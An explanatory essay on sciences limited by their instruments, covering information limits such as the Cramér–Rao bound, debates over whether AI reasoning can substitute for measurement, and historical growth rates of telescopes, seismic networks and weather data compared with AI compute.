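# Sciences limited by their instruments, and how far AI can speed them up

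## What it means for a science to be limited by measurement

Researchers in astronomy, oceanography, seismology, Earth observation and crop science depend on measurements of things that nobody can bring into a laboratory or speed up. An AI system can run a million analyses of a wheat trial overnight, but it cannot make this year's wheat ripen sooner or shorten a telescope's survey. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey of the southern sky at the end of June 2026, according to the US Department of Energy's *Action! NSF–DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory Begins Capturing the Greatest Cosmic Movie* (2026), so its last images will not be taken before 2036.

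An instrument-limited science is a field whose rate of discovery depends mainly on how much it can measure, rather than on how well its researchers or their machines can reason. Its measurement capacity is how much useful data it can collect per year, given the sensitivity, coverage and number of its instruments. If AI makes analysis cheap and very good, the effect on such a field depends on how fast measurement capacity can grow and how much more researchers can learn from existing data.

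### Four limits on measurement

A field's measurements can fall short in four ways. Sensitivity is how weak a signal an instrument can detect above its noise. If a galaxy is too faint for a telescope, it can't be distinguished from the glow of the night sky in the image. Coverage is where and when instruments are observing. Rubin covers the southern sky every few nights, so its images will not show a star that explodes near the north celestial pole. Record length is the number of years of comparable observations. A star that brightens and fades over thirty years will complete only a third of its cycle during Rubin's ten-year survey. The number of independent samples is how many separate instances of something are measured, not how many times each is measured. A thousand wheat plots at one site in one summer provide only one sample of summer weather.

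Researchers can easily overlook a shortage of independent samples, because the data files may be enormous. Suppose that weather makes the yield of a wheat variety vary by 10% from year to year. The average over four seasons is then uncertain by about 5% (10% divided by the square root of four). Getting below that requires more seasons, because extra plots at the same site in those four seasons would have the same weather. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, an extreme form of the problem that they call cosmic variance.

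### Why analysis has a ceiling

The ceiling is easiest to calculate for sensitivity, particularly sensitivity to starlight. Photons, the smallest units of light, arrive at random even from a perfectly steady star, so repeated exposures of equal length give different counts. If the average count is N, individual counts scatter around it by about √N. Astronomers call this scatter photon noise. The relative error of one exposure is therefore about √N/N, or 1/√N. The error is 10% with 100 photons and 1% with 10,000, and halving it takes four times the light.

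In the 1940s, statisticians settled whether a cleverer method could do better than 1/√N. Their answer rests on Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on the quantity one wants to know. It is high when a small change in that quantity noticeably changes the data. For example, one star might deliver 10,000 photons per exposure on average and another 10,050. Counts from either star scatter by about 100, so the two sets of counts overlap almost completely, and a single exposure is poor evidence of which star the telescope was pointing at. If the second star delivered 11,000, one exposure would be enough to tell them apart.

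The Cramér–Rao bound, which C. R. Rao published in 1945 and Harald Cramér in 1946, turns this into a limit on precision:

σ² ≥ 1/I

Here I is the Fisher information in the data, and σ² is the variance (the square of the typical error) of any unbiased estimate, one that is right on average. For a bright star and a perfect detector, I equals 1/N. The smallest possible variance is therefore N, as *Stellar Photometry and Astrometry with Discrete Point Spread Functions* sets out, and the smallest possible error is √N. This means that no better method than simple counting could remove photon noise. For a very faint star, the smallest variance depends instead on the background light under the star's image, so a darker sky or a sharper image improves the best achievable precision.

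The information limit of a dataset is the best precision that any method can reach from it, under a stated model of how the data arise. The limit is the same no matter who or what analyzes the data. Hans-Martin Adorf, who promoted the Cramér–Rao bound among astronomers in the 1990s, called the bound "independent of any particular data analysis method" in the conference volume *Science with the Hubble Space Telescope -- II*.

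A related result, the data processing inequality, holds that no processing step between the raw data and the final estimate can increase the information the data contain about the quantity of interest. Li and Huang (2023), in *A statistical resolution measure of fluorescence microscopy with finite photons*, give a short proof for microscope images. Suppose a program turns a raw image into a cleaned one by a fixed rule. Anyone who has the raw image can produce the cleaned one, so having both gives exactly as much information as having the raw image alone. Having both also gives at least as much information as having only the cleaned image. The cleaned image therefore contains no more information than the raw one, although it may be far easier to read.

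Neural networks are subject to the same inequality, and experiments indicate that good ones come close to the limit. In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) tracked Fisher information layer by layer through a network that estimated the position of a small figure on a slide. The images were so dim that camera noise dominated the signal. Once well trained, the network preserved the information from input to output and performed near the limit. Further training made its estimates worse because it began to fit accidental features of its training examples.

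*Model-free estimation of the Cramér-Rao bound for deep-learning microscopy in complex media* (Starshynov, Weimar and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, locating a reflective target hidden behind a flowing suspension of particles that scattered laser light into random speckle. At one level of scattering, the bound on precision from a single camera frame was 5.0 micrometers. A convolutional network, a standard design for images, approached this bound, and a variant with coordinates built into its layers was equally precise, with much less systematic error. Three of the four designs appeared to beat the bound early in training, but only because they started by guessing zero for every position. Constant guesses have no spread but are nearly always wrong, and the bound applies only to estimates that are right on average.

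### A star in 10,000 photons

Suppose a telescope collects 10,000 photons from a star in a one-hour exposure. The smallest possible error on the star's brightness is then 1%, but suppose the observatory's software pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw images into measurements, reaches only 4%. A perfect pipeline would cut the error fourfold. Astronomers using the old pipeline would need a 16-hour exposure to match it, because quadrupling the light only halves the error. The better software therefore saves 15 hours of telescope time. Such an improvement, from better analysis of the same data, is an analysis gain, and researchers often express it as the amount of extra data that would give the same improvement.

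The gain stops at 1%. Reaching 0.5% takes 40,000 photons, which requires a four-hour exposure or a mirror twice as wide. Reaching 0.1% takes a million photons, or 100 hours with the original telescope.

Real pipelines do fall short of the limit on precision. *A review on fundamental bounds and estimators for photometry and astrometry* (Espinosa, Mendez and colleagues, 2025) compares the common methods for measuring the positions and brightnesses of stars. Ordinary least squares, which picks the values that minimize the squared differences between the model and the pixels, is close to optimal for the position of a faint star but clearly worse than the bound for a bright one. Another common method, estimating and subtracting the sky background before measuring the star, loses information that a joint estimate of both would keep. Maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed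 counts most probable, comes very close to the bound when the signal is strong. So a near-optimal method already exists for isolated stars, and AI can add little beyond speed and a better description of the detector and the blur.

Software also cannot restore information that the instrument failed to record. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a misshapen main mirror that blurred its images. Espinosa and colleagues recount that Jakobsen and colleagues used the Cramér–Rao bound in 1992 to calculate how much sensitivity one of Hubble's cameras had lost because of the flaw, regardless of how astronomers processed the images. Image-sharpening programs had some success, according to *HST image restoration current capabilities and future prospects*, but NASA still needed new optics, which astronauts installed in December 1993.

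### Two ways round the bound

The Cramér–Rao bound applies to particular data under a particular model. Researchers can get more precise estimates than it allows by adding knowledge from outside the data, or by using information in the data that earlier methods discarded.

Outside knowledge may be a theory or an earlier measurement. Statisticians call it a prior when they express it as probabilities before looking at the new data. It adds to the information in the data. If an older catalog gives the star's brightness to within 1%, combining that value with an independent new measurement of the same precision reduces the error to about 0.7%, as if the telescope had collected twice as many photons. Espinosa and colleagues report that, for measuring positions, priors help most when the signal is weak or the detector's pixels are coarse.

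A prior can also come from simulation. *Full-shape analysis with simulation-based priors* (2024) uses simulated galaxy catalogs to narrow down how galaxies trace the underlying matter, and applies the resulting priors to the Baryon Oscillation Spectroscopic Survey (BOSS), a large map of galaxies. Limits on certain statistical traces of inflation, a proposed burst of expansion in the very early universe, improved by about 40%, equivalent to doubling the survey's volume. The improvement is only as trustworthy as the simulations, because a mistaken prior also shrinks the stated error while moving the answer away from the truth.

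Most analyses begin by summarizing the data, which leaves some of the information unused. Cosmologists usually reduce a map of galaxies to its power spectrum, which records how strongly galaxies cluster at each scale but omits other information, such as the shapes that groups of three or more galaxies form. *SimBIG* (2023) instead applied a neural network to the map itself. The Simons Foundation's *Astrophysicists Use AI to Precisely Calculate Universe’s ‘Settings’* (2024) reports that the SimBIG project, using 109,636 BOSS galaxies, matched the precision of a traditional analysis of around four times as many. This matters because the number of galaxies available to observe is limited.

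Bayer, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Field-Level Inference from Galaxies*, point out that some studies report large gains of this kind over traditional summaries and others only small ones. They tested methods for measuring a characteristic spacing between galaxies that cosmologists use as a ruler. The test used 1,000 simulated catalogs for each of two types of galaxy sample, modeled on those of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument. A neural network reduced the errors by 35% for a sample of luminous red galaxies. For a denser and nearer sample, methods that use the full map reduced them by up to 46%. If errors shrink with the square root of the volume surveyed, a 35% reduction is equivalent to having about 2.4 times the data. These gains are substantial, but a real survey has errors that a simulation may lack.

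There are also signs of where gains of this kind end. In *Towards Practical Field-Level Inference for Weak Lensing*, Omori, Zeghal and colleagues (2026) simulated maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' shapes by the matter in front of them, and analyzed them in two very different ways. One method reconstructed the simulated universe's starting conditions, about 8 million numbers, along with the cosmological quantities of interest. The other used neural networks to compress each map and estimate those quantities directly. Both gave tighter results than the power spectrum, and they agreed closely with each other, as expected if both had used nearly all the information in the maps. This agreement isn't proof, because both methods relied on the same physical model.

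### One-off gains and sustained growth

Better analysis multiplies the value of data by a fixed factor, but only once. Horne, in *An Optimal Extraction Algorithm for CCD Spectroscopy* (1986), described a better way to read the spectrum of a star or galaxy from an electronic detector. When background noise dominated, the method gave the same improvement over conventional procedures as 70% more exposure time. Astronomers could also apply it to every later spectrum. But the method already delivers the maximum possible signal-to-noise ratio, so nobody can get another 70% gain from the same spectra.

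Measurement capacity can keep growing. If a field doubled its capacity every five years, to take a hypothetical rate, it would make 16 times as many observations per year after 20 years, matching the gain in the star example, and 32 times as many after 25. Even an instrument that never improves keeps adding data. After ten years of steady operation, Rubin will have taken about ten times as many images as after one, which reduces the photon noise in the combined images by a factor of about three.

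Very capable AI could therefore give an instrument-limited science a burst of results, as researchers find the unused information in its archives within a few years instead of a few decades. Afterwards the field would again advance at the pace of new measurements, though each would be more useful than before. The burst will be small where existing methods are already near the information limit, as they are for the brightness of an isolated star. It may be much larger where decades of records still await a thorough analysis. Meteorologists have already benefited in this way from reanalysis, in which they run a single modern system over decades of old weather observations.

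## The dispute over whether intelligence can make up for missing data

Writers on AI disagree about how large such a burst could be. Some think scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their data, so a much better reasoner would need few new measurements. Others reply that reasoning alone cannot reveal a fact that no instrument has recorded. Two essays from 2008 present the opposing cases clearly.

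### The case for intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses a story to argue that intelligence can make up for missing data. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit. The flickering stops after 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte. Physicists then have ten years to think before the next batch. They narrow the explanations to two, one being that the bits are a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. The second batch supports that theory, and by the fifth, the bits are almost exactly what the physicists expect.

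Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, concludes that scientists, including Einstein, have come nowhere near "making efficient use of sensory data". He says that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be inferred from data. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half the probability a reasoner still gives to competing hypotheses, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. At that rate, 20 ideal bits could single out one theory from a million equally likely ones. He complains that people hear that inference is limited and assume the limit must be close to what humans already achieve.

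A computational physicist called the apple passage "wrong, or at least misleading" in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). One difficulty is that three webcam frames contain practically no evidence about whether Newton's theory or general relativity is right. At 30 frames per second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple released from rest falls about two centimeters. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by around one part in a billion. By a rough calculation, the predicted positions after that fall are less than an atom's width apart, while one webcam pixel might cover a millimeter.

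The claim is more plausible if it is only about thinking of the theory. Mathematicians had already worked out the geometry Einstein used, and a machine could have combined it with gravity. But a reasoner that considers every simple theory also considers a great many wrong ones, and it needs data to discard them. In Yudkowsky's story, too, a whole civilization spends ten years on the first batch of data without settling on one theory. Then the first 128 bits of the second batch, about two minutes of flickering, count heavily against one of the competing theories. The third batch forces a major revision of the theory that won.

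### The case for measurement

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, disputes the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone, which he calls "thinkism". He points out that cells grow and age at their own pace, so experiments on them take days, months or years however clever the experimenter is. Simulations can run faster, but researchers must still check them against the real process, which runs at its own speed. Even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, he writes, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new". He still expects AI to accelerate science, but not to produce instant discoveries.

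Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI cracks the protein folding problem in a few hours and has the resulting proteins delivered within days. Part of that scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, now predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, credits it with solving a fifty-year-old challenge and puts the number of structures released at more than 200 million (*Introductory Notes*, 2026, which opens an issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences). Laboratories could not have measured that many proteins in any reasonable time. But AlphaFold's developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it also shows how valuable a good archive is.

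Kelly's "nothing new" is too strong for another reason. The SimBIG project got more precise results from galaxies that astronomers had already mapped, without a new telescope. A defensible version of his claim is that physicists without a collider could learn only what existing data contain.

In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, an essay in the same issue of *Dædalus*, Anima Anandkumar (2026) argues that science has no shortage of ideas. An AI that proposes more of them only adds to the candidates scientists must sort through, she writes, because testing them by experiment is "the real bottleneck". She proposes building AI models that simulate physics in enough detail to make many experiments unnecessary. Such models should help most where scientists know the governing equations and want to predict how a new design will behave. They help less when scientists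 need to find out the present state of the world. For example, a simulation can't establish how warm the Southern Ocean is at a depth of four kilometers unless someone has measured enough of it.

Recent results show how differently a field advances when it needs no measurements. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, in ten days of November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. A computer could check the proof, but to find out whether the framework describes nature, physicists will have to measure something for which it and its rivals predict different values.

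### Kepler, Mercury and gravitational waves

Astronomers have sometimes had to wait for data and sometimes for ideas, and Johannes Kepler needed both. From 1576 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent more than twenty years measuring the positions of the planets with large naked-eye instruments. His measurements were accurate to about two arcminutes, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon, and were several times more accurate than earlier ones. Kepler started working on the Mars observations in 1600. His best theory with a circular orbit missed some of Tycho's positions by eight arcminutes, an error that less accurate data would have hidden. He abandoned the circle and in 1609 published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse. A modern computer could have saved Kepler years of arithmetic, but he would still have needed Tycho's decades of observations.

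Mercury is a better example for those who favor intelligence, because astronomers had the key measurement for 56 years before anyone had a theory that explained it. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, was shifting faster than Newton's theory could explain. Later calculations put the excess at about 43 arcseconds per century, a little over a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier suggested that an unseen planet was responsible, and astronomers searched for it for decades. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the shift.

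According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), Einstein started from principles of symmetry rather than from Mercury, found a theory that satisfied them, and only then turned to observations. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, goes further and argues that the data were too scarce for anyone to have reached the theory by generalizing from them. Mercury still mattered as a check. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated the shift from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds. Einstein later gave this result as one of his reasons for dropping that version.

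Einstein predicted gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, in 1916, but the first detection came in September 2015, at the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO). The wave changed the length of the detector's four-kilometer arms by a few thousandths of the width of a proton. No analysis of older data could have revealed it, because no earlier instrument was sensitive enough to record it.

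Better thinking would have removed some of that delay. Physicists argued into the 1950s about whether gravitational waves carried energy. LIGO depends on lasers, which engineers first built in 1960, although Einstein had described the underlying effect in 1917. A more intelligent civilization might have had lasers by the 1930s, but it would still have had to build the detector and wait for waves from two colliding black holes to reach Earth.

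### A test with a 1911 cutoff

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity on its own (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). He calls this the Einstein Test and offers it as a test of human-level intelligence, but it also bears on whether physicists at the time lacked data or ideas.

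Researchers have begun to build models that could take such a test. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of historical text, with a cutoff two years later than Hassabis's. Such a model has to be trained from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it knows. But modern models are trained on trillions of tokens, so a model trained on only 54 billion might fail because it had too little text to learn to reason well. In that case, researchers would learn little from the failure about the evidence available in 1911.

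A pass would show that a sufficiently good reasoner could have reached the theory from the measurements and mathematics of 1911. This would support Yudkowsky, though less than it seems to, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the principle that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent and a first calculation of how gravity bends starlight. The training text would therefore contain some of the steps toward the theory. The examiners would also know that an answer existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks tests with a date cutoff above ordinary rediscovery but below a prospective test, in which researchers record the question and the system's configuration before anyone knows the answer.

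Passing the test also wouldn't show that the machine could have known its theory was right. Mercury's orbit would have supported the theory, but astronomers could not measure the bending of starlight until the solar eclipse of 1919. General relativity is also a favorable test case, because a human did find it with the data available at the time. Nobody knows whether existing data are enough to identify dark matter, for example. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems rediscover old theories but produce no comparable new ones, the remaining theories may be too complex, or impossible to test with available experiments.

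AI may also still need to improve. In *EurekaBench* (2026), a set of research tasks from several sciences, AI agents were better than human scientists at predicting observations but substantially worse at deriving scientific insights.

### Returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects two views in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024): that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and that shortages of data would leave it with little to add. He borrows the economic concept of marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes asking how much extra intelligence would add, and lists five things that can limit its returns: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some systems, human constraints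 such as laws, and the laws of physics.

His example of missing data is particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, "other than perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator". That exception is important to his argument because he expects intelligence to get around many limits over time by inventing new methods and building new instruments. He objects to treating AI as merely a tool for analyzing data.

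Amodei's best evidence comes from biology. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, partly because these discoveries have tended to come from small, inventive projects. Astronomers and physicists often need much larger projects. Manyika cites the physicist Tess Smidt's observation that instruments such as LIGO take decades to build, while AI advances almost monthly.

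Other writers sort fields by what holds them back. Manyika observes that most of AI's successes in science so far involve abundant data, and places fields with sparse data or chaotic behavior beyond an "intractable frontier", at least for now. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, contrasts high-energy physics, where the main difficulty is now managing complexity, with research on fusion plasmas, which is limited by data. Amodei, however, considers particle physics short of data. They can both be right, because most of the petabytes of data from the Large Hadron Collider concern processes that existing theory already describes well. More of these data would do little to decide between theories that differ only at higher energies.

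### The elasticity of substitution

Economists have a standard way to describe how far one input can stand in for another. Let M be a field's measurement, A its analysis and Y its output of discoveries, with all three equal to 1 today. One possible relationship is:

Y = 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/A)

If A rises tenfold while M stays at 1, output rises to 1.82. A hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. With unlimited analysis, the second term vanishes and output reaches 2, which is only double the original rate of discovery.

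This result depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which users of two inputs change the ratio between them when the relative price changes by 1% and output stays the same. The higher σ is, the more easily one input replaces the other. The general formula is Y = (0.5M^ρ + 0.5A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Setting ρ to −1 gives the equation above, with an elasticity of 0.5. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = √(M × A). The table shows output when measurement stays at 1.

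| Analysis (A) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

When the elasticity exceeds one, analysis can replace measurement, and a field with no measurements would still make discoveries, as mathematics does. Any fixed dataset has an information limit, so the elasticity must be below one for estimating a physical quantity. Kelly's remark about the collider corresponds to an elasticity of zero, where output equals the smaller input and extra analysis adds nothing.

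Yudkowsky grants that a ceiling exists, so his position fits better with different weights in the equation than with an elasticity above one. The equation assumes that measurement and analysis each have a weight of 0.5. If measurement has a weight of 0.01 and analysis 0.99, more analysis can raise output up to a hundredfold. The weights probably differ between fields, and even between questions within a field, depending on how much information researchers have left unused.

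With equal weights, the equation gives an output of 2M when analysis is unlimited, so discoveries can then increase only as fast as measurement (M) does. In Amodei's longer-term argument, M also increases, because some of the added intelligence goes into designing and building instruments.

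## How fast measurement capacity has grown

Records of measurement capacity go back decades, and in one case four centuries. Growth rates are easiest to compare as doubling times, the number of years a quantity takes to double if it grows by the same percentage each year. Growing tenfold takes about 3.3 times as long. The pixel counts of astronomical cameras have doubled about every three years since the early 1980s, while the largest telescope mirrors have taken nearly fifty years to double in width.

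### Telescope mirrors

Galileo's telescope of 1609 had a lens about 37 millimeters wide, according to *The Era of Extremely Large Optical Telescopes* (2026). The first Keck telescope in Hawaii, which began observing in the early 1990s, has a mirror ten meters wide. In *The Historical Growth of Telescope Aperture* (2003), Racine compiled the widths of the main lenses or mirrors of 177 telescopes and found that width had doubled about every 50 years since Galileo. For the largest working reflecting telescopes of the last 300 years, it doubled every 48 years. Their mirror area, which determines how much light they collect, therefore doubled about every 24 years.

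The growth came in steps, because each way of building telescopes eventually reached a limit. The single-lens telescopes of the 17th century doubled in aperture every 25 years, a rate that would have led to 100-meter apertures by 1900. But to keep colors from blurring the image, makers had to build the telescopes about 150 times as long as the lens was wide, which made them unmanageable. Single-piece glass mirrors reach a limit near 8.4 meters, according to *Characterization of the stabilized nulling interferometry testbed PERSÉE* (2026). Keck's designers exceeded that limit with a mirror made of 36 segments, which computers keep aligned.

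Telescope growth has also paused for long periods. The 5.08-meter Hale Telescope in California opened in 1948 and remained the world's largest effective telescope for 45 years. In 2003, astronomers were planning telescopes of 20 to 100 meters for the following decade or so, and Racine warned that this would be a dramatic break with history. None of them opened in the 2010s, and today's largest optical telescope, at 10.4 meters, is barely wider than Keck. The Extremely Large Telescope, under construction in Chile, will have a 39-meter mirror, a size that Racine's trend for the largest reflectors would not reach until the 2090s.

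Benn (2002), in *Ground-based optical telescopes*, fitted a doubling time of about eight years to the total collecting area of all telescopes. This apparently faster rate must be too high, because the plot included a 30-meter telescope in 2010 and a 100-meter one in 2020, and neither was built. The 100-meter mirror alone would have had roughly ten times the combined area of the dozen 8-to-10-meter telescopes counted in *Instruments on large optical telescopes* (2016).

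### Cameras and survey speed

Astronomers gained sensitivity far more quickly from better detectors than from bigger mirrors. Around 1980 they began to replace photographic plates with CCDs, electronic image sensors that were more than ten times as sensitive from the start (Tyson 2010, *Optical Synoptic Telescopes*). Getting ten times the light from a bigger mirror would have taken about 80 years at the historical rate of growth.

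An early CCD survey used a single sensor with 160,000 pixels, and the Rubin Observatory's camera has 3.2 billion. That is a 20,000-fold increase in a little over 40 years, or a doubling about every three years. *Wide-field CCD imaging at CFHT* describes a camera of about 17 million pixels that astronomers first used in Hawaii in November 1994. Pixel counts doubled roughly every two years from the early survey to that camera, and roughly every four years from that camera to Rubin's.

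Growth has been slower still since 2010. In that year, the Pan-STARRS survey in Hawaii was already testing a camera with 1.44 billion pixels (*Uniformity and Stability of the LSST Focal Plane*, 2019), and Rubin's camera has only 2.2 times as many. By 2010, designers had filled much of the area where a telescope forms a sharp image, so more pixels add little unless the telescope has a wider field of view.

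Étendue is a better measure of a telescope's survey capacity than pixel count. It is the telescope's effective collecting area multiplied by the area of sky in one exposure, and it determines how fast the telescope can survey the sky to a given faintness. In Tyson's comparison, Pan-STARRS has an étendue of 13 m² deg², and Rubin has 319 m² deg². Rubin's camera was installed on its telescope in 2025, about 15 years after Pan-STARRS, so survey speed doubled roughly every 3.2 years between the two. Tyson also estimated that Rubin would scan the sky 100 times faster than a survey from around 2000, which implies a doubling time of 3.8 years.

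Tyson attributes most of the long-run growth in survey output to detectors and computers, because the total collecting area of telescopes stayed fairly constant. But a larger mirror accounts for a factor of at least 14 in the 25-fold gain from Pan-STARRS to Rubin. Rubin's mirror collects as much light as an unobstructed one 6.7 meters wide, compared with at most 1.8 meters for Pan-STARRS. With camera growth slowing, another jump of that size would probably require another large telescope, or many small ones.

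### Radio telescopes

Sensitivity to radio waves has grown much faster than the size of telescope mirrors. Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues report in *The Exploration of the Unknown* that the faintest detectable radio sources became about a million times fainter in 60 years, so sensitivity doubled every three years. Ekers (2012) also gives a doubling time of three years in *The History of the Square Kilometre Array (SKA)*, but bases it on a 100,000-fold improvement since 1940. An improvement of that size over 72 years works out to a doubling time of 4.3 years.

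Most of this improvement came from electronics. Radio astronomers express a receiver's noise as a temperature, and *Studying pulsars with the SKA and other new facilities* gives 5,000 kelvin for the equipment of Grote Reber, who built a pioneering radio telescope in the 1930s. Modern receivers run at about 20 kelvin, which makes them 250 times more sensitive. They also take in a range of frequencies some 500 times wider, which improves sensitivity by another factor of 20 to 25. Together, these two changes improve sensitivity more than 5,000-fold. Larger dishes and other changes would account for the remaining factor of about 20 in Ekers's 100,000. The Parkes telescope in Australia became 400 times more sensitive after 1962 with the same 64-meter dish.

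Astronomers cannot repeat these gains. Wilkinson and colleagues found that receivers were already operating near their fundamental limits and that bandwidths would soon be comparable to the observing frequency. The remaining option was a larger collecting area, which is expensive. The Square Kilometre Array, a telescope with many antennas in Australia and South Africa, is meant to provide it. Astronomers had a clear vision of the array by 1990, but construction did not start until 2021.

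### Seismic stations and weather observations

Global networks of seismic stations have grown about as slowly as telescope mirrors. *Achievements and Prospects of Global Broadband Seismographic Networks After 30 Years* (Ringler, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) reports that the British seismologist John Milne had about 30 instruments around the world in the early 1900s. The two main global research networks now have 180 stations between them. The number of stations has therefore grown sixfold in about 120 years, doubling every 47 years on average.

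Most of that growth happened in the 1960s, because the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests and needed to distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes. Before 1960, seismology in the United States received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year, and Congress provided it. By 1967, engineers had finished a standardized worldwide network of 100 to 150 stations.

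The number of stations has risen little since then, but the instruments are much better. Early stations recorded on paper, while today's transmit digital data almost immediately and detect motion ranging from rapid shaking to movements that take a day. The 2022 study's lead author told Eos, a magazine for Earth scientists, that coverage is still sparse in the ocean basins and central Africa. *Albuquerque Seismological Laboratory Strategic Vision* (Ringler, Wilson and colleagues), which covers 2026 to 2036, lists maintaining basic operations among the laboratory's foundational tasks and expanding its networks among its aspirations.

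Networks can also shrink. China's municipal and county-level seismic stations fell from 1,826 in 2015 to 1,355 in 2017 and had recovered only to 1,737 by 2023, according to DBnomics' *Number of Municipality/County-level Seismic Stations*.

Counting measurements gives a faster growth rate because the count includes data from many national and local networks. The International Seismological Centre in Britain collects their readings, such as the times when earthquake waves reach each station. *Notes on the history of the International Seismological Centre* (Adams, 2010) gives 38,000 readings for a typical month in 1978 and 140,000 by 1995, which means the number doubled about every nine years.

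Weather observations have grown at a similar rate. ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), provides a more consistent historical series because it processes every year with the same system. It used about 750,000 observations a day for 1979 and about 24 million a day for 2018, a doubling every eight years. ECMWF takes in about 800 million observations a day, according to its *Reanalysis* (2026), but that figure is not comparable with ERA5's because forecasters receive far more observations than they use. They leave many out because neighboring satellite measurements often repeat one another or share the same errors.

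### Comparison with AI computing power

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, 2026). The table compares this growth with that of the measurement series.

| Quantity | Period | Doubling time (years) | Time to grow tenfold (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
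| New AI computing capacity per quarter | 2024–2026 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| Pixels per astronomical camera | Early 1980s–2025 | 3 | 10 |
| Radio telescope sensitivity | 1940 to 2000s | 3–4.3 | 10–14 |
| Survey speed | 2000–2025 | 3.8 | 12.5 |
| Weather observations used in ERA5 | 1979–2018 | 8 | 26 |
| Seismic readings collected | 1978–1995 | 9 | 30 |
| Collecting area of largest telescope | About 1700–2000 | 24 | 80 |
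| Stations in global seismic networks | About 1900–2022 | 47 | 155 |
| Aperture of largest telescope | About 1700–2000 | 48 | 160 |

If these rates continued for ten years, new computing capacity would grow about 10,000-fold and camera pixels tenfold, while the largest telescope would be about 15% wider. The computing rate may well not last. It has already fallen from roughly sixfold a year in 2023, and it covers only a short boom, whereas the other series cover 17 to about 300 years.

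Measurement capacity has grown fastest where scientists could use components that other industries were already improving. Astronomers benefited from progress in sensors, amplifiers and chips, much of which was paid for by makers of consumer electronics and communications equipment. A telescope mirror or a seismic station has no comparable mass market. Somebody has to pay for each one, build it on a suitable site and maintain it for decades. Growth in weather and seismic data falls in between, because cheap electronics and data links multiply the readings from each satellite or station, but agencies still have to launch the satellites and install the stations.

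Ekers, in *The Future of Radio Astronomy*, says exponential growth can be sustained by spending more money or by using technological advances from other areas. Braun, in *The Square Kilometer Array Interferometer*, considers new technology more important than the cost of a facility. The seismic network of the 1960s shows what money can achieve when a government urgently wants the data. Racine makes a similar point with particle accelerators, whose energy rose about a millionfold in 60 years, doubling every three years. He suggests that large collaborations were part of the reason, since papers in high-energy physics had 10 to 20 times as many authors as papers in astronomy.

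The slow rates in the table can therefore change. AI companies have increased their computing capacity partly by spending much more on it, as the United States did with seismology around 1960.

### More data and more knowledge

Knowledge grows more slowly than data. *Rubin Observatory on the Eve of the LSST* (Marshall, 2026) says that Rubin will collect more data than all earlier optical and infrared observations combined. That will not double what astronomers know, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, and an error that all the measurements share does not shrink.

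Some discoveries depend more on the length of a record than on its volume. Seismologists compared nearly identical earthquakes recorded at the same stations decades apart and found evidence that the rotation of the Earth's inner core changes. Adding stations would not have produced this finding sooner. A geophysicist quoted in the Seismological Society of America's *Global Seismology* (2025) says it needed 50 years of data.

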